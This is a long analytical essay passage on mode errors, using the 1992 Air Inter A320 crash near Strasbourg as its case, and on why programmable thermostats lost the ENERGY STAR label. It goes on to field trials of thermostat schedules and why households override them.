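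That second owner may have made a mode error. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such errors among airline pilots in the 1990s, when cockpits had many automatic modes, some of which could engage without a direct command from the pilot. They argued that keeping track of the active mode had become a demanding task. Pilots have far more training than thermostat owners and usually work in pairs, so their errors are a good test of whether expertise solves the problem.

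### The 1992 accident near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach one runway but switched to another to avoid a delay. The captain briefed the new approach, which called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller's radar guidance then left the aircraft to one side of the approach track, so the pilots had to line it up, prepare it for landing and begin the descent all at once.

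On the A320, pilots set the descent with one knob and read the setting in one window. A button switched between flight-path-angle mode, where the number was an angle in degrees, and vertical-speed mode, where it was a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a 3.3-degree descent appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with the name of the active mode nearby.

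The aircraft began its descent from 5,000 feet at the correct distance from the airport, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. Roughly 45 seconds later it struck a mountain at 2,620 feet. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives about 4,300 feet as the aircraft's normal height at that point. The crash killed 87 people, and nine survived.

The flight recorders had not stored the autopilot's mode, so the official Commission of Investigation (1993) inferred it by simulating the descent in both modes and comparing the results with the recorded flight. In angle mode, even the steepest angle the pilots could select, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The investigators also compared the descent rates at which the autopilot began to ease the aircraft out of its initial dive. This rate should have been about 2,250 feet per minute in vertical-speed mode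 with a target of 3,300, and about 1,965 in angle mode with the steepest setting. The recorded rate was about 2,250. The investigators concluded that vertical-speed mode was "almost certainly" active.

The investigators were much less sure why the autopilot had that target. They called two explanations "quite probable". In one, the crew thought they were in angle mode, having forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button, and entered 3.3 degrees. In the other, the captain knew that vertical-speed mode was active but dialled the briefed figure from memory without thinking about its units. Only the first is a mode error, but both would have left "33" in the window. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) concluded that nobody could establish the reason for the descent rate "with any degree of certainty". The FAA's account is somewhat stronger, calling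 the selection error "highly probable".

The investigators thought it less likely that the captain had spun the knob to a rough value and forgotten to refine it. One full turn changed the vertical speed by 3,200 feet per minute, so the movement was possible, but landing on the two digits of the briefed angle would have been quite a coincidence.

An equipment fault was also possible but unlikely. Investigators knew of one control panel that had sent wrong values to the autopilot in about 1.4 million hours of A320 flight. From reported incidents, they estimated that crews made a mode error and failed to notice it for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, which would be about 14 times in 1.4 million hours. Both the fault count and the error rate depend on what airlines reported, and the Commission of Investigation warned that reporting tends to understate how often things go wrong.

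The entry was fatal because neither pilot corrected it in time. The descent was four times as fast as intended, the nose was unusually low and the aircraft was gaining speed. But the pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway and skipped many of the required callouts and height checks. They had barely talked during the flight. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. The captain had flown more than 8,800 hours in all.

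### How a thermostat hold compares

Someone who means to override a thermostat's schedule for one cold morning can make the same kind of error by pressing hold instead, and the screen shows 70°F either way.

The A320's instruments showed the abnormal descent at once, but the crew had less than a minute to act. A household can cancel a thermostat hold at any time but may not notice anything wrong. The house is warm when people get home, as it would have been under the schedule, and the wasted fuel is only part of a monthly bill that also depends on the weather.

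The longer an error lasts, the more likely investigators are to find it. If a household presses hold by mistake after an average of three years of correct running and takes a year to notice, its thermostat will be wrong a quarter of the time. A cockpit error that occurs once in 100,000 flying hours and lasts a minute is present for about one six-millionth of flying time. The number of thermostats found on hold therefore doesn't show how often people press the wrong button, even if every hold is a mistake, because a few unnoticed errors can account for many wrong settings.

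### What training and better displays have fixed

Explaining a thermostat to its owner may not change what the owner does. Bill worked out part of the feedback theory during his interview, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Three other people told Kempton they had repeatedly failed to convince a spouse that turning up the thermostat didn't heat the house faster. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with research Kempton describes, in which physics students reinterpreted their lessons to fit the theories of motion they already had.

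Letting people see how the system works may do more. Kempton reports from related research that people chose the feedback theory on their own when they could see the heating system operate. They might still need to learn about heat loss to avoid the husband's mistake about setbacks. Pritoni and colleagues recommend both education and better interfaces, but their survey measured beliefs only once, so it couldn't show whether either would help.

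Training more clearly helps pilots, since they make mode errors fairly often while learning to fly the aircraft and usually catch them quickly. Air Inter responded to the accident partly by no longer pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320, a change the Commission of Investigation dates to April 1992. But the commission thought no level of training could rule out another lapse in cross-checking. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it asked for unambiguous units on the control panel and for the target value to appear on the pilots' main display.

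The manufacturer later changed the panel to show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for "-3.3". The change would probably have helped under either of the two leading explanations. The FAA's account doesn't give error rates before and after the change, so the argument for it rests on reasoning about the design.

Displays and alerts can't prevent every unwanted descent. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an incident in which the crew raised the target altitude from 3,000 to 5,000 feet while the autopilot was levelling off. The autopilot reverted to vertical-speed mode, with a triple click, a white box around the mode and flashing guidance bars. The aircraft then descended at up to 2,600 feet per minute until the crew took over manually at a low altitude. The alerts showed that the mode had changed,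 but the pilots still had to work out what the aircraft would do next.

The evidence is better for alarms that respond to the result. A ground proximity warning system uses an aircraft's height above the ground and other flight data to warn of a coming collision, whatever its cause. The FAA reports that US airliner crews flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when the US began requiring the system. From 1979 to 1989 there were three such accidents in all. Air traffic controllers also changed their procedures during this period, so the alarm may not account for the whole drop. But of 64 crews who reported an alert to a confidential US safety database between 1983 and 1991, at least 35 said it had prevented an accident.

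The Strasbourg aircraft had no such system. Air Inter had tested early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because they produced too many false alarms, and French rules did not require them. False alarms are a common reason for disuse, though here the decision was made by an airline rather than a pilot. By 1992 the technology had improved, and the airline had begun buying the equipment for its A320s but had not yet installed it.

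An equivalent alarm would be harder to build for a thermostat. Every crew wants to avoid a mountain, so the cockpit alarm works without information about a particular crew's intentions. A thermostat with an occupancy sensor could warn that it was heating an empty house, but a household that keeps the heat on for a dog would consider that a false alarm.

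## Why the United States withdrew its efficiency label from programmable thermostats

From 1995 to 2009, manufacturers could put the ENERGY STAR label on qualifying programmable thermostats. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme, then withdrew the label because it had no good evidence that the thermostats were saving energy. EPA gave as one reason that the thermostats were too hard to program, which is the explanation later accounts often give. It also found that many owners had already been turning the heat down by hand, so even a well-programmed schedule saved them little.

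### The promised savings

When EPA introduced the label, it suggested that a programmable thermostat could save a homeowner about $180 a year (Peffer and colleagues). *Destined to Disappoint* (Malinick, Wilairat and colleagues, 2012) gives the promised saving as 10% to 30% of heating and cooling bills.

Thermostats had to ship with an energy-saving schedule stored. ENERGY STAR's Version 1.1 specification gives this example of an acceptable heating schedule: 70°F from 6 am, 62°F from 8 am, 70°F from 6 pm and 62°F from 10 pm. Engineers had a rule of thumb, from 1970s simulations, that lowering the temperature by 1°F for eight hours a night cuts gas use by about 1%. By that rule, the eight-degree setback at night saves 8%. If the saving grows in proportion to the hours, the ten-hour daytime setback adds another 10%, for a total of about 18%.

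That is well within the promised range, but only for a household that used to keep its house at 70°F around the clock and now runs the schedule. Peffer and colleagues contrast programmable thermostats with insulation and efficient refrigerators, which save energy once installed.

EPA's specification called for thermostats that customers could adjust "with little difficulty", and manufacturers had to consider holding focus groups to check this. But EPA did not require thermostats to pass a usability test, and manufacturers certified their own products.

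### The five studies

EPA began working with manufacturers on a stricter specification in 2002, but four years later it proposed giving up on one. In a letter of 26 January, EPA (2006) told manufacturers that it had seen no conclusive evidence that labelled thermostats saved energy or money, presumably because of how people used them. EPA cited five field studies in which programmable thermostats had achieved no significant saving over other thermostats, but did not name them. Peffer and colleagues summarise five studies that are probably the same ones.

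| Place and year | Organisation | Homes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1996 | Connecticut Natural Gas | 100 | No significant change in behaviour |
| Wisconsin, 1999 | Energy Center of Wisconsin | 299 | No significant saving or change in behaviour |
| Florida, 2000 | Florida Solar Energy Center | 150 | No saving, and some increases |
| Pacific Northwest, 2001 | Bonneville Power Administration and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | 150 | No significant saving or change in behaviour |
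| California, 2004 | Southern California Edison | Not given | Savings depend on behaviour and can be positive or negative |

Not all five studies measured the saving and found it to be zero. The Californian report was at least partly a modelling exercise, judging by its title, which Malinick and colleagues cite and which describes predicting savings using "Occupant Behavior & Simulation". According to *Programmable Thermostats that Go Berserk* (Nevius and Pigg, 2000), the Connecticut researchers did find savings. These were smaller than expected because some owners stopped using the programs and many had already been turning the heat down by hand.

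A small study can easily miss a modest saving, so a finding of "no significant saving" does not rule one out. The Wisconsin results show how large a saving such a study could have missed.

### The Wisconsin study

In 1998 and 1999, the Energy Center of Wisconsin surveyed 299 randomly selected households that owned and lived in detached houses. Auditors inspected each house and checked what kind of thermostat it had, so the results do not depend on owners knowing which kind they had. Even with payments of $50 or $100, only about one in nine eligible households took part, though after weighting they resembled the state's other homeowners fairly closely.

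A third of the homes had a programmable thermostat, and 83% of the owners of these thermostats said they used the automatic features. Nevius and Pigg asked everyone what temperatures they kept in winter.

| Average reported setting | Manual thermostat | Programmable thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| While people are asleep | 66.9°F | 65.7°F |
| While someone is awake at home | 68.7°F | 69.4°F |
| While nobody is home during the day | 66.4°F | 65.8°F |
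| Average, weighted by hours at home | 67.8°F | 67.7°F |

Among owners of programmable thermostats, 82% reported lowering the heat at night, compared with 44% of people without one. The owners kept their homes 1.2°F cooler during eight hours of sleep, a reduction of 9.6 degree-hours a day. But they also kept them 0.7°F warmer while someone was awake at home, which was about 12.6 hours on a typical weekday, and this added back 8.8 degree-hours. The study can't show whether the thermostats encouraged people to choose warmer days or whether people who like a warm house were more likely to buy one.

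To measure actual energy use, Nevius and Pigg analysed 147 gas-heated homes whose bills let them separate heating from other uses of gas. They compared the fuel used per square foot, adjusting for the weather, insulation and air leakage. Homes with programmable thermostats used an estimated 2.5% less energy for heating, with a 90% confidence interval from 10% less to 5% more. (The published coefficients give 2.8%, but the difference hardly matters with an interval that wide.)

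So the thermostats might have saved nothing, or as much as the engineers' rule of thumb implies for a full nightly setback. If the true saving was 6%, a study with this precision would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant saving. The Wisconsin study is reasonable evidence against an average saving of 18%, but very weak evidence against a saving of 5%.

The comparison probably also made the thermostats look a little better than they were, since nobody had assigned them at random. Their owners scored slightly higher on a measure of support for saving energy, and they might have used less fuel with any thermostat.

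The researchers interviewed 30 of the households in person, which helps explain why people did or did not use schedules. Seven households with manual thermostats already turned them down in winter, and six of those saw no point in buying a programmable model. Another seven kept a constant temperature, and six of them said they would continue. Some had someone at home nearly all day, and others heated mostly with a wood stove. One household had heard of a programmable thermostat that "went berserk" and overheated a house.

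Two households had bought a programmable thermostat and given up on its schedule. One had lost the instructions and could not reset the thermostat after a power cut, so it kept the house at a constant temperature. The other disliked the factory settings but could not work out how to change them, even with the instructions, so it used the override. Both clearly had difficulty with programming, but more households saw no use for a schedule.

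### Studies that found savings

Other researchers did find savings, often with much larger samples. Peffer and colleagues cite an analysis of energy bills from about 7,000 households that attributed a 6% reduction in gas use to programmable thermostats. A study of more than 25,000 households in Quebec found a 3.6% reduction in energy use. In a Seattle survey with 2,300 respondents, homes with programmable thermostats used 9% less electricity on average.

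All three figures fall inside the Wisconsin interval, although the studies measured somewhat different things. Most houses in Quebec have electric heating with a thermostat in each room, so the 3.6% may not apply to an American house with one central thermostat.

Much of the 9% saving in Seattle probably comes from differences between the homes or the people in them other than the type of thermostat. There, 86% of people with programmable thermostats lowered the heat at night, compared with 60% of those with manual ones. If each extra household that did so saved 8% of its heating energy, the 26-point gap would account for an average saving of only about 2% of heating energy, and an even smaller share of all electricity.

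The analysis of 7,000 households is harder to dismiss. It is probably the consultancy RLW Analytics's study for GasNetworks, which offered rebates on labelled thermostats in the Northeast. People who apply for a rebate may be unusually keen to cut their bills, so the 6% may not apply to everyone. ACHR News, a trade paper for heating and cooling contractors, reported in September 2008 that EPA considered the study too limited and too focused on New England. Two of the studies that counted against the label came from Connecticut, which is in New England, and Wisconsin, so a regional focus isn't a sufficient objection by itself. But EPA required a nationwide saving before labelling a product, so it could reasonably demand broader evidence for a label than against one.

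EPA also replied that the study did not prove that the label had made a difference, which was a separate question from whether programmable thermostats save more energy than manual ones. If a programmable thermostat without the label works just as well as a labeled one, the label does not help shoppers choose, even if both save energy.

Manufacturers had started responding to the Wisconsin results years earlier. In March 2001, ACHR News quoted Don Miller of Honeywell, who agreed with most of the study and accepted that a household already setting back its thermostat by hand would see no saving. Miller thought the industry should teach people to use setbacks and sell them thermostats that were easier to use. John Sartain of White-Rodgers, another manufacturer, answered that a user could save up to 33% with two 10°F setbacks a day, depending on the location.

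Sartain's figure is plausible for some houses. When it is 50°F outside, lowering the indoor temperature from 70°F to 60°F roughly halves the heat loss, though a house in such a mild climate needs less heating in the first place. But the figure measures how much a careful user could save compared with keeping a constant temperature, while EPA needed to know how much typical buyers saved compared with their previous habits.

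### What people did with the old thermostat

Malinick and colleagues examined those previous habits in a programme for small businesses. In 2010, a utility sent installers door to door offering to replace manual thermostats with programmable ones for free. The installers also entered each customer's preferred schedule, so customers did not have to work out the programming. The following spring, researchers telephoned customers and got usable answers from 180.

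The utility's forecast assumed that every business had kept its old thermostat at a constant setting and now used setbacks on the new one. The survey sorted the businesses by what they had actually done before and after:

| | New thermostat kept constant | New thermostat set back |
|---|---|---|
| **Old thermostat kept constant** | 9% (no saving) | 27% (saving) |
| **Old thermostat set back by hand** | 1% (higher energy use) | 64% (saving, increase or no change) |

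The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Ninety per cent of the businesses were using setbacks on their new thermostats, so failure to use them can explain only a small part of the shortfall. The main reason was that 64% had already been using setbacks before they got the new thermostats, and only 27% had made the change the forecast relied on.

If the 27% of businesses that changed from a constant temperature to a setback each saved 8%, and the rest saved nothing, the average saving would be about 2%. The 8% is an assumption based on the rule of thumb for an eight-degree nightly setback; nobody measured the businesses' fuel use. Still, the example shows that a thermostat can work as advertised for some buyers and save very little on average. A study as noisy as Wisconsin's would need roughly 2,000 homes to distinguish a 2% saving from zero.

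When Malinick and colleagues compared the reported temperatures and hours in more detail, they found 37% of the expected reduction for heating and 27% for cooling. Businesses that had already used setbacks shortened them by about an hour and a half a week for heating and nearly four hours for cooling. The researchers suspect that people used to turn the heat up when they arrived, while the new thermostats start the heating before anyone gets there. That uses more energy, but the staff no longer spend their first half-hour in a cold shop, which may be what the owner wanted.

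The weakest part of this evidence is people's memory of the old thermostat. Researchers visited a few of the businesses and found that the new settings closely matched the telephone answers, but they couldn't check the old settings because the old devices were gone. Some people may have exaggerated how reliably they used to turn the heat down. In the GasNetworks study, customers who said they controlled a manual thermostat used more gas than the other customers without a rebate. If that pattern holds for the businesses, more than 27% of them could have saved energy.

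Homes may also differ from shops and offices, which are usually empty at night. Nevius and Pigg's table shows that 44% of Wisconsin homes set back manual thermostats at night. Malinick and colleagues give this figure as 67%, which is the share of homes that had a manual thermostat at all, and argue that it is similar to the 60% in Seattle. Because fewer households were already setting back, a programmable thermostat would have had more room to save energy in Wisconsin than in the small-business programme.

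### From an education campaign to suspension

EPA had reached a similar explanation by 2006. According to Malinick and colleagues, it found that households saved nothing by switching from a manual to a programmable thermostat if they used setbacks with both or with neither. EPA concluded that "only the behavior saves, not the box".

EPA therefore proposed replacing the label with an education campaign. Manufacturers would print a graphic on their packaging and advertising encouraging people to use setbacks. Because EPA thought the saving came from the behaviour, it was willing to allow the graphic on manual thermostats too. The campaign would have targeted the roughly half of households that did not lower the heat at night and the about 7% that did not lower it when the house was empty during the day.

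BuildingGreen's *Energy Star to Stop Certifying Programmable Thermostats* reported that EPA planned to end certification during 2007. When EPA met with industry that February to discuss the plan, attendees worried that removing the label would confuse buyers, and several argued for keeping it and adding more education. EPA later dropped the special educational mark and, in February 2008, approved a revised specification that kept the ordinary label for the time being. It committed to finding better requirements by March 2009 or suspending the label at the end of that year.

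EPA missed its own deadline. ENERGY STAR's *Programmable Thermostats Specification* dates the next draft to 29 October 2009, two months before EPA suspended the label for all newly manufactured programmable thermostats on 31 December. EPA still believed that the thermostats could save significant amounts of energy, but said that questions remained about the net savings under the old specification.

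Many accounts give a simpler reason. Consumer Reports' *Programmable thermostats are no longer part of the federal Energy Star program* (2009) mentioned only one of the concerns EPA had investigated, that the devices were difficult to use. Peffer and colleagues wrote that EPA ended the label because it had found that programming difficulties and unfamiliar terms kept consumers from using programmable thermostats effectively.

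Poor usability was certainly part of the reason for the withdrawal. By January 2005, EPA had concluded that people had trouble programming the thermostats and did not understand terms such as "set point" and "default". ACHR News also cites a Honeywell study in which 70% of homeowners found programmable thermostats too difficult to operate. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 83% of Wisconsin owners who said they used the automatic features, although people may use a feature they find difficult.

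EPA's first finding in 2005 was that people used programmable thermostats much as they had used manual ones. In its 2006 letter, EPA also said that labelled thermostats differed little from unlabelled ones and that buyers were confused about whether the device saved energy by itself. It worried too that setbacks would undermine efforts to install air conditioners of the right size, presumably because a small unit takes longer to cool a house that has warmed up during the day. Easier programming would have solved few of these problems.

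### From ease of use to savings in the home

EPA nevertheless tried to write a standard for ease of use. In February 2010, it announced a new label for "climate controls", with a usability score that it would develop with the Department of Energy (EPA, 2010). It hoped to finish by October. Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats* (2011) describes the sort of tasks the lab's researchers wanted to measure, such as switching a thermostat on or lowering the temperature before going away.

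The work took much longer than EPA had hoped. ENERGY STAR's *Climate Controls Specification Version 1.0* lists three drafts by April 2012, as well as plans for several laboratories to try out the same usability test. On 9 June 2014, EPA dropped the minimum requirements for ease of use and decided to recognise thermostats that saved energy in people's homes.

In a December 2015 presentation, ENERGY STAR staff explained that having a capable device did not guarantee energy savings, because "Behavior dominates". People who are able to enter a setback in a usability test may not want one. *Field Evaluation of Programmable Thermostats*, an experiment in 77 apartments, also found no effect of usability on energy-saving behaviour.

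EPA completed the new label for internet-connected thermostats on 23 December 2016. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Ends the Thermostat Wars by Introducing First-Ever Smart Thermostat Specification* (2017) describes it as the first ENERGY STAR specification to measure savings with data from people's homes rather than a laboratory test. Manufacturers can no longer certify their own products. They must submit combined data from many homes to an outside certifier, and resubmit periodically to keep the label. Under ENERGY STAR's instructions, the data must cover 12 months and show that heating and cooling equipment ran less.

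EPA said the average user of a certified thermostat would save more than 8% of heating and cooling energy, or about $50 a year, much less than the $180 it had suggested in 1995. Nest's learning thermostat was the first to qualify, according to Utility Dive, and ENERGY STAR counted seven certified models by June 2017.

Using data from homes solves part of the old problem, since a thermostat that everyone leaves on hold should not qualify. But a connected thermostat starts recording only once it is installed, so its data don't show the household's previous habits. Alan Meier says in a conference presentation that EPA's software estimates savings by comparing a home with a hypothetical version of itself, which he calls a "self-referential counterfactual".

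Suppose savings are measured against a hypothetical home that stays at 70°F all night. A household that used to turn its thermostat down to 62°F every evening, and now has a schedule that does the same, would appear to save about 8% even though its fuel use has not changed. Reported savings could therefore exceed the reduction in people's bills. Two randomised experiments found little evidence that smart thermostats reduced energy use.

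### The label in 2026

Programmable thermostats without an internet connection still can't earn the label, but the label for connected thermostats remains in use. ENERGY STAR's *Connected Thermostats for Partners* gave manufacturers until 1 February 2026 to submit field data under the Version 1.0 specification. EPA has been discussing a second version since 2021, and the latest draft listed in ENERGY STAR's *Smart Thermostats Specification Version 2* dates from November 2024.

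Utilities also still use the label to decide which thermostats to subsidise. PSEG Long Island's *ENERGY STAR Certified Smart Thermostats Eligible for up to $100 Rebate* (2026) offers rebates until the end of December and updated its list of eligible models in September.

The agency responsible for the label has changed. Freedman reported in September on arrangements to move the programme to the Department of Energy, in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026). The transfer was official by early November, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國逾30商業團體籲國會 能源之星計畫應直接資助能源部* (商傳媒, 2026). More than 30 American business groups had asked Congress to send the programme's funding, at least $33 million, directly to the department.

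### What the withdrawal establishes

EPA found no reliable evidence that replacing a manual thermostat with a programmable one reduced energy use. It did not establish that the average saving was zero, and the larger studies suggest there may have been a modest saving. EPA also did not measure whether people's settings matched what they wanted, which had never been a condition for the label.

Three households could all buy a programmable thermostat and save no energy. The first wants 70°F all day and keeps it there. The second used to turn the heat down by hand and now has a schedule that does the same, but no longer wakes up to a cold house. The third wants the temperature to drop when everyone is asleep or out, but can't work out how to program this and leaves the thermostat on hold. All three would look like failures in a study of energy bills, though only the third has mis-specified what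 it wants.

Such a study can also count a wrong setting as a success, because the schedule that left someone cold on Wednesdays used less fuel than the right one would have.

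## Overridden schedules and the preference for comfort

Two sets of randomised experiments show more than energy bills can about why households go without setbacks, because researchers recorded what people did when a thermostat already had an energy-saving schedule or made one easy to enter. People often chose comfort over the schedule, but it is harder to tell whether they were making a mistake.

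### A setback that needed no programming

*Field Evaluation of Programmable Thermostats* reports an experiment in 77 apartments in an affordable housing block in Revere, Massachusetts. In the winter of 2011–12, researchers from the Fraunhofer Center for Sustainable Energy Systems replaced each apartment's thermostat with one of two Honeywell models, assigned at random. One had a high usability score, and the other was a basic model that was harder to use. Both came set to ENERGY STAR's example schedule, which lowered the target temperature to 62°F at night and during the day. Residents paid for their own heating.

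Sensors recorded the room temperature every ten minutes and logged each time the furnace switched on or off. They worked properly in 63 apartments. The winter was mild, so the most useful readings come from days and nights when it was below freezing outside.

| | Harder thermostat | Easier thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments with usable data | 31 | 32 |
| Average temperature on cold nights | 71.6°F | 71.2°F |
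| Average of the lowest temperatures on cold nights | 69.4°F | 69.5°F |
| Apartments averaging 62°F or less on cold nights | 1 | 1 |
| Average temperature on cold days | 71.8°F | 71.6°F |
| Apartments that ever used a hold | 49% | 25% |
| Average temperature during a hold | 75.3°F | 74.4°F |

Only two of the 63 apartments, about 3%, kept to the default night setback. If people avoided setbacks mainly because programming is hard, many more should have kept it, since residents only had to leave the thermostat alone, and those who found it most confusing had the most reason to do so. The two groups also used the same amount of gas, which counts against EPA's hope that easier thermostats would save energy.

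With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference in setback use of up to about 13 percentage points. Even with a difference that large, most residents in both groups would not have used a setback.

Four residents, all with the harder model, reprogrammed their thermostats, and none wanted a cool night. One chose 78°F for 16.5 hours a day, and the other three chose temperatures between 70°F and 75°F. Everyone else who wanted a warm apartment had to use holds or overrides. The factory schedule changed four times a day, so a resident who used overrides to stay at 72°F around the clock had to enter them repeatedly. In a survey at the end of the study, 56% of respondents said their household adjusted the thermostat at least twice a day.

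The researchers took those answers as a sign that residents didn't understand programmable schedules. Some probably didn't, and easier controls might have helped them enter 72°F for every period, which would have saved them effort without reducing their gas use.

The 3% probably undercounts the thermostats set to 62°F, because the sensors measured air temperature, not the setting. On many days, apartments stayed above 68°F or 70°F all night without the furnace running. Using only cold nights reduces this problem but may not remove it. The researchers simulated a typical apartment and concluded that manual overrides were the most likely reason rooms stayed warm, although they compared the simulation with measurements from only two apartments.

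They offer three explanations for the result. Even the better thermostat may have been too hard to use, residents may not have connected its settings with their bills, or they may have understood it well enough and preferred to be warm. The first is hard to reconcile with a setback that required no effort. The third fits what residents reported in surveys. On average, they felt most comfortable at 72°F in one survey and 73°F in another, close to the temperatures the sensors recorded.

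The second explanation is still possible, and it matters because a person who would turn the heat down if they knew the cost has mis-specified what they want. The cost was probably small. By the engineers' rule of thumb, the night setback would save about 8%, or 27 cents a night for someone who spends $100 a month on heat. The researchers cite a higher estimate of 3% per degree, which would raise the saving to 80 cents. Nobody asked the residents whether they would sleep at 62°F to save either amount.

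The Fraunhofer team argues that if people on low incomes won't lower the heat to save money, richer people are unlikely to. That is reasonable if we consider income alone, but an apartment next to other heated apartments needs less fuel than a detached house, so keeping it warm costs less. Someone with a large, draughty house might lower the heat.

### Smart thermostats in 1,379 Californian homes

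A larger pair of trials tested thermostats that people could control by phone. In 2012 and early 2013, recruiters signed up 1,379 households at malls, markets and festivals in northern and central California. All owned their homes and had central air conditioning and a smartphone. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised November 2024) compared the energy use of 689 households that were randomly offered a free smart thermostat with that of 690 that kept their old one.

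Installers fitted the new thermostat in 73% of the households offered one. Another 19% of households declined, and the rest had technical problems. People who accept a thermostat may differ from those who refuse, so the researchers compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference. If the offer had cut average energy use by 1%, the saving in homes that installed the thermostat would have been 1% divided by 0.73, or about 1.4%.

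| | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the thermostat | 0.09% less | 1.7% more |
| 95% interval, from the published standard errors | 3.9% less to 3.7% more | 2.2% less to 5.6% more |
| Engineers' prediction for these homes | 1.3% less | 4.0% less |

The trials therefore rule out average savings above about 4% for electricity and 2% for gas. *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, an earlier draft by Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2021), gave limits of 4.3% and 2.9%.

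The gas result contradicts the engineers' prediction, but the electricity result doesn't. Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model rejects both predictions, but its standard error for electricity is 1.9% of average use, larger than the 1.3% saving the engineers predicted. The percentages also cover all of a home's electricity or gas use. If air conditioning accounts for a fifth of a home's electricity, the 15% saving on cooling advertised by the manufacturer, Nest, would lower the total by only 3%, which the trials can't exclude either.

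To find out why the savings were so small, the researchers examined a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the new thermostats. The log covers July 2012 to January 2013, mostly in northern California. Almost every household programmed its thermostat, typically on the day of installation. The scheduled temperatures averaged 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling. Both settings use slightly less energy than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually making the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

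Brandon and colleagues conclude that users undid the benefits of their own schedules. This is plausible, but the researchers could tell from the log only that the overrides used more energy than the schedules would have. They couldn't tell whether the overrides used more than the household's old habits, because they didn't know what thermostat each household had before and how it had used it. Some households may have kept the same temperatures as before.

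Their comparison of gas use gives the theory only limited support. Households that overrode the schedule more often than the median used about as much gas as those that overrode it less often. Only the top tenth stood out, using about 32% more than the control group. The number of scheduled temperature changes predicted gas use better. Households that scheduled more changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less.

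Brandon and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show cause and effect, because they group households by what they did after getting the thermostat. For example, households in the treatment group that were missing from the log used 12% more gas than the control group. The thermostat can't have caused this difference, since many of those households had never installed it.

Some overrides were part of a sensible plan. A small number of households scheduled about 55°F in the morning, which practically switched off the heating, then turned it up by hand at a different time each afternoon or evening. They seem to have left home at the same time each day but returned at varying times.

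Suppose somebody gets home at any time between four and eight, and the furnace takes two hours to warm the house from 62°F to 70°F. A schedule that has the house warm by four keeps it warm for an average of two hours before anyone arrives, wasting 16 degree-hours. If the house stays at 62°F until the person presses override on arrival, they sit through 8 degree-hours of cold while it warms up. If they mind a degree-hour of cold as much as a wasted one, overriding every day is the better choice, even though every override in the log would look like a departure from an efficient schedule.

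### Why people override

A person may override a schedule because their hours are irregular, because they misjudged what would feel comfortable, because they are giving in to a temptation they will regret, or because someone else wrote the schedule. The direction of the override is the same in all these cases, but other evidence could help to tell them apart.

| Reason for the override | Evidence that would support it | What the person would want changed |
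|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Similar overrides most days, especially to schedules entered in different weather | The schedule |
| Changed circumstances | Overrides that track visitors, illness or irregular hours | Only that day's setting |
| Weak will | Regret afterwards, or a request for a lock on the thermostat | The override |
| Another household member | Changes made from different phones, or settings that go back and forth | Depends on whom one asks |

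**Wrong forecasts.** Economists have found that people tend to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which they call projection bias. A simple version of the idea is:

predicted want = future want + α × (present want − future want)

Here α is the strength of the bias, from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for someone who assumes that nothing will change. Suppose someone setting a thermostat in a mild October is happy with 62°F at night but will want 70°F in January. If α is 0.5, they enter 66°F and spend January turning it up by four degrees.

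Purchases show the same pattern. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that customers were 3.95% more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* covers more than 40 million vehicle sales and finds that the weather on the day of the sale strongly influences whether people buy a convertible or a four-wheel drive.

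Given these findings, some people probably enter a poor heating schedule in warm weather. The northern Californian households joined between July and October and mostly programmed their thermostats right away, so many probably chose winter temperatures in summer or early autumn. The researchers could test this by checking whether households that enrolled in July overrode their heating schedules more often than those that enrolled in October.

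A catalogue customer makes one decision, but a thermostat user discovers the error every cold evening, so projection bias explains the first week of overrides better than the tenth. Someone who keeps correcting the same setting has presumably learned what they want but hasn't changed the schedule to match.

The design of the Californian thermostat may have contributed to this. When a user's override saved energy, the thermostat prompted the user to choose whether to make the change permanent. Users whose overrides used more energy got no prompt and had to edit the schedule themselves to make the change permanent.

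A schedule that works on most days can be wrong for an unusual one. In *The Impact of Climate Change*, an analysis of smart thermostat data, households that let the thermostat choose between heating and cooling responded less to unusual temperatures, and their heating use stayed high. More manual changes might have saved some of that energy.

For many homes, the standard schedule is wrong on ordinary days too. In Pritoni and colleagues' survey, 57% of households said somebody was home nearly all the time. When these households override the schedule during the day, they may just be correcting it. They may still want a setback at night, and the survey's volunteers may be at home more than most people.

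Weak will is a plausible explanation for the overrides, because the comfort of heat comes at once and the bill comes weeks later, but neither experiment tested for it. One test would be to offer people a thermostat that blocks late-night overrides or delays them by ten minutes. People who see their overrides as lapses should be willing to accept it. If nearly everyone declines, weak will is probably not the main explanation, although some people may decline only because they worry about an unusually cold night.

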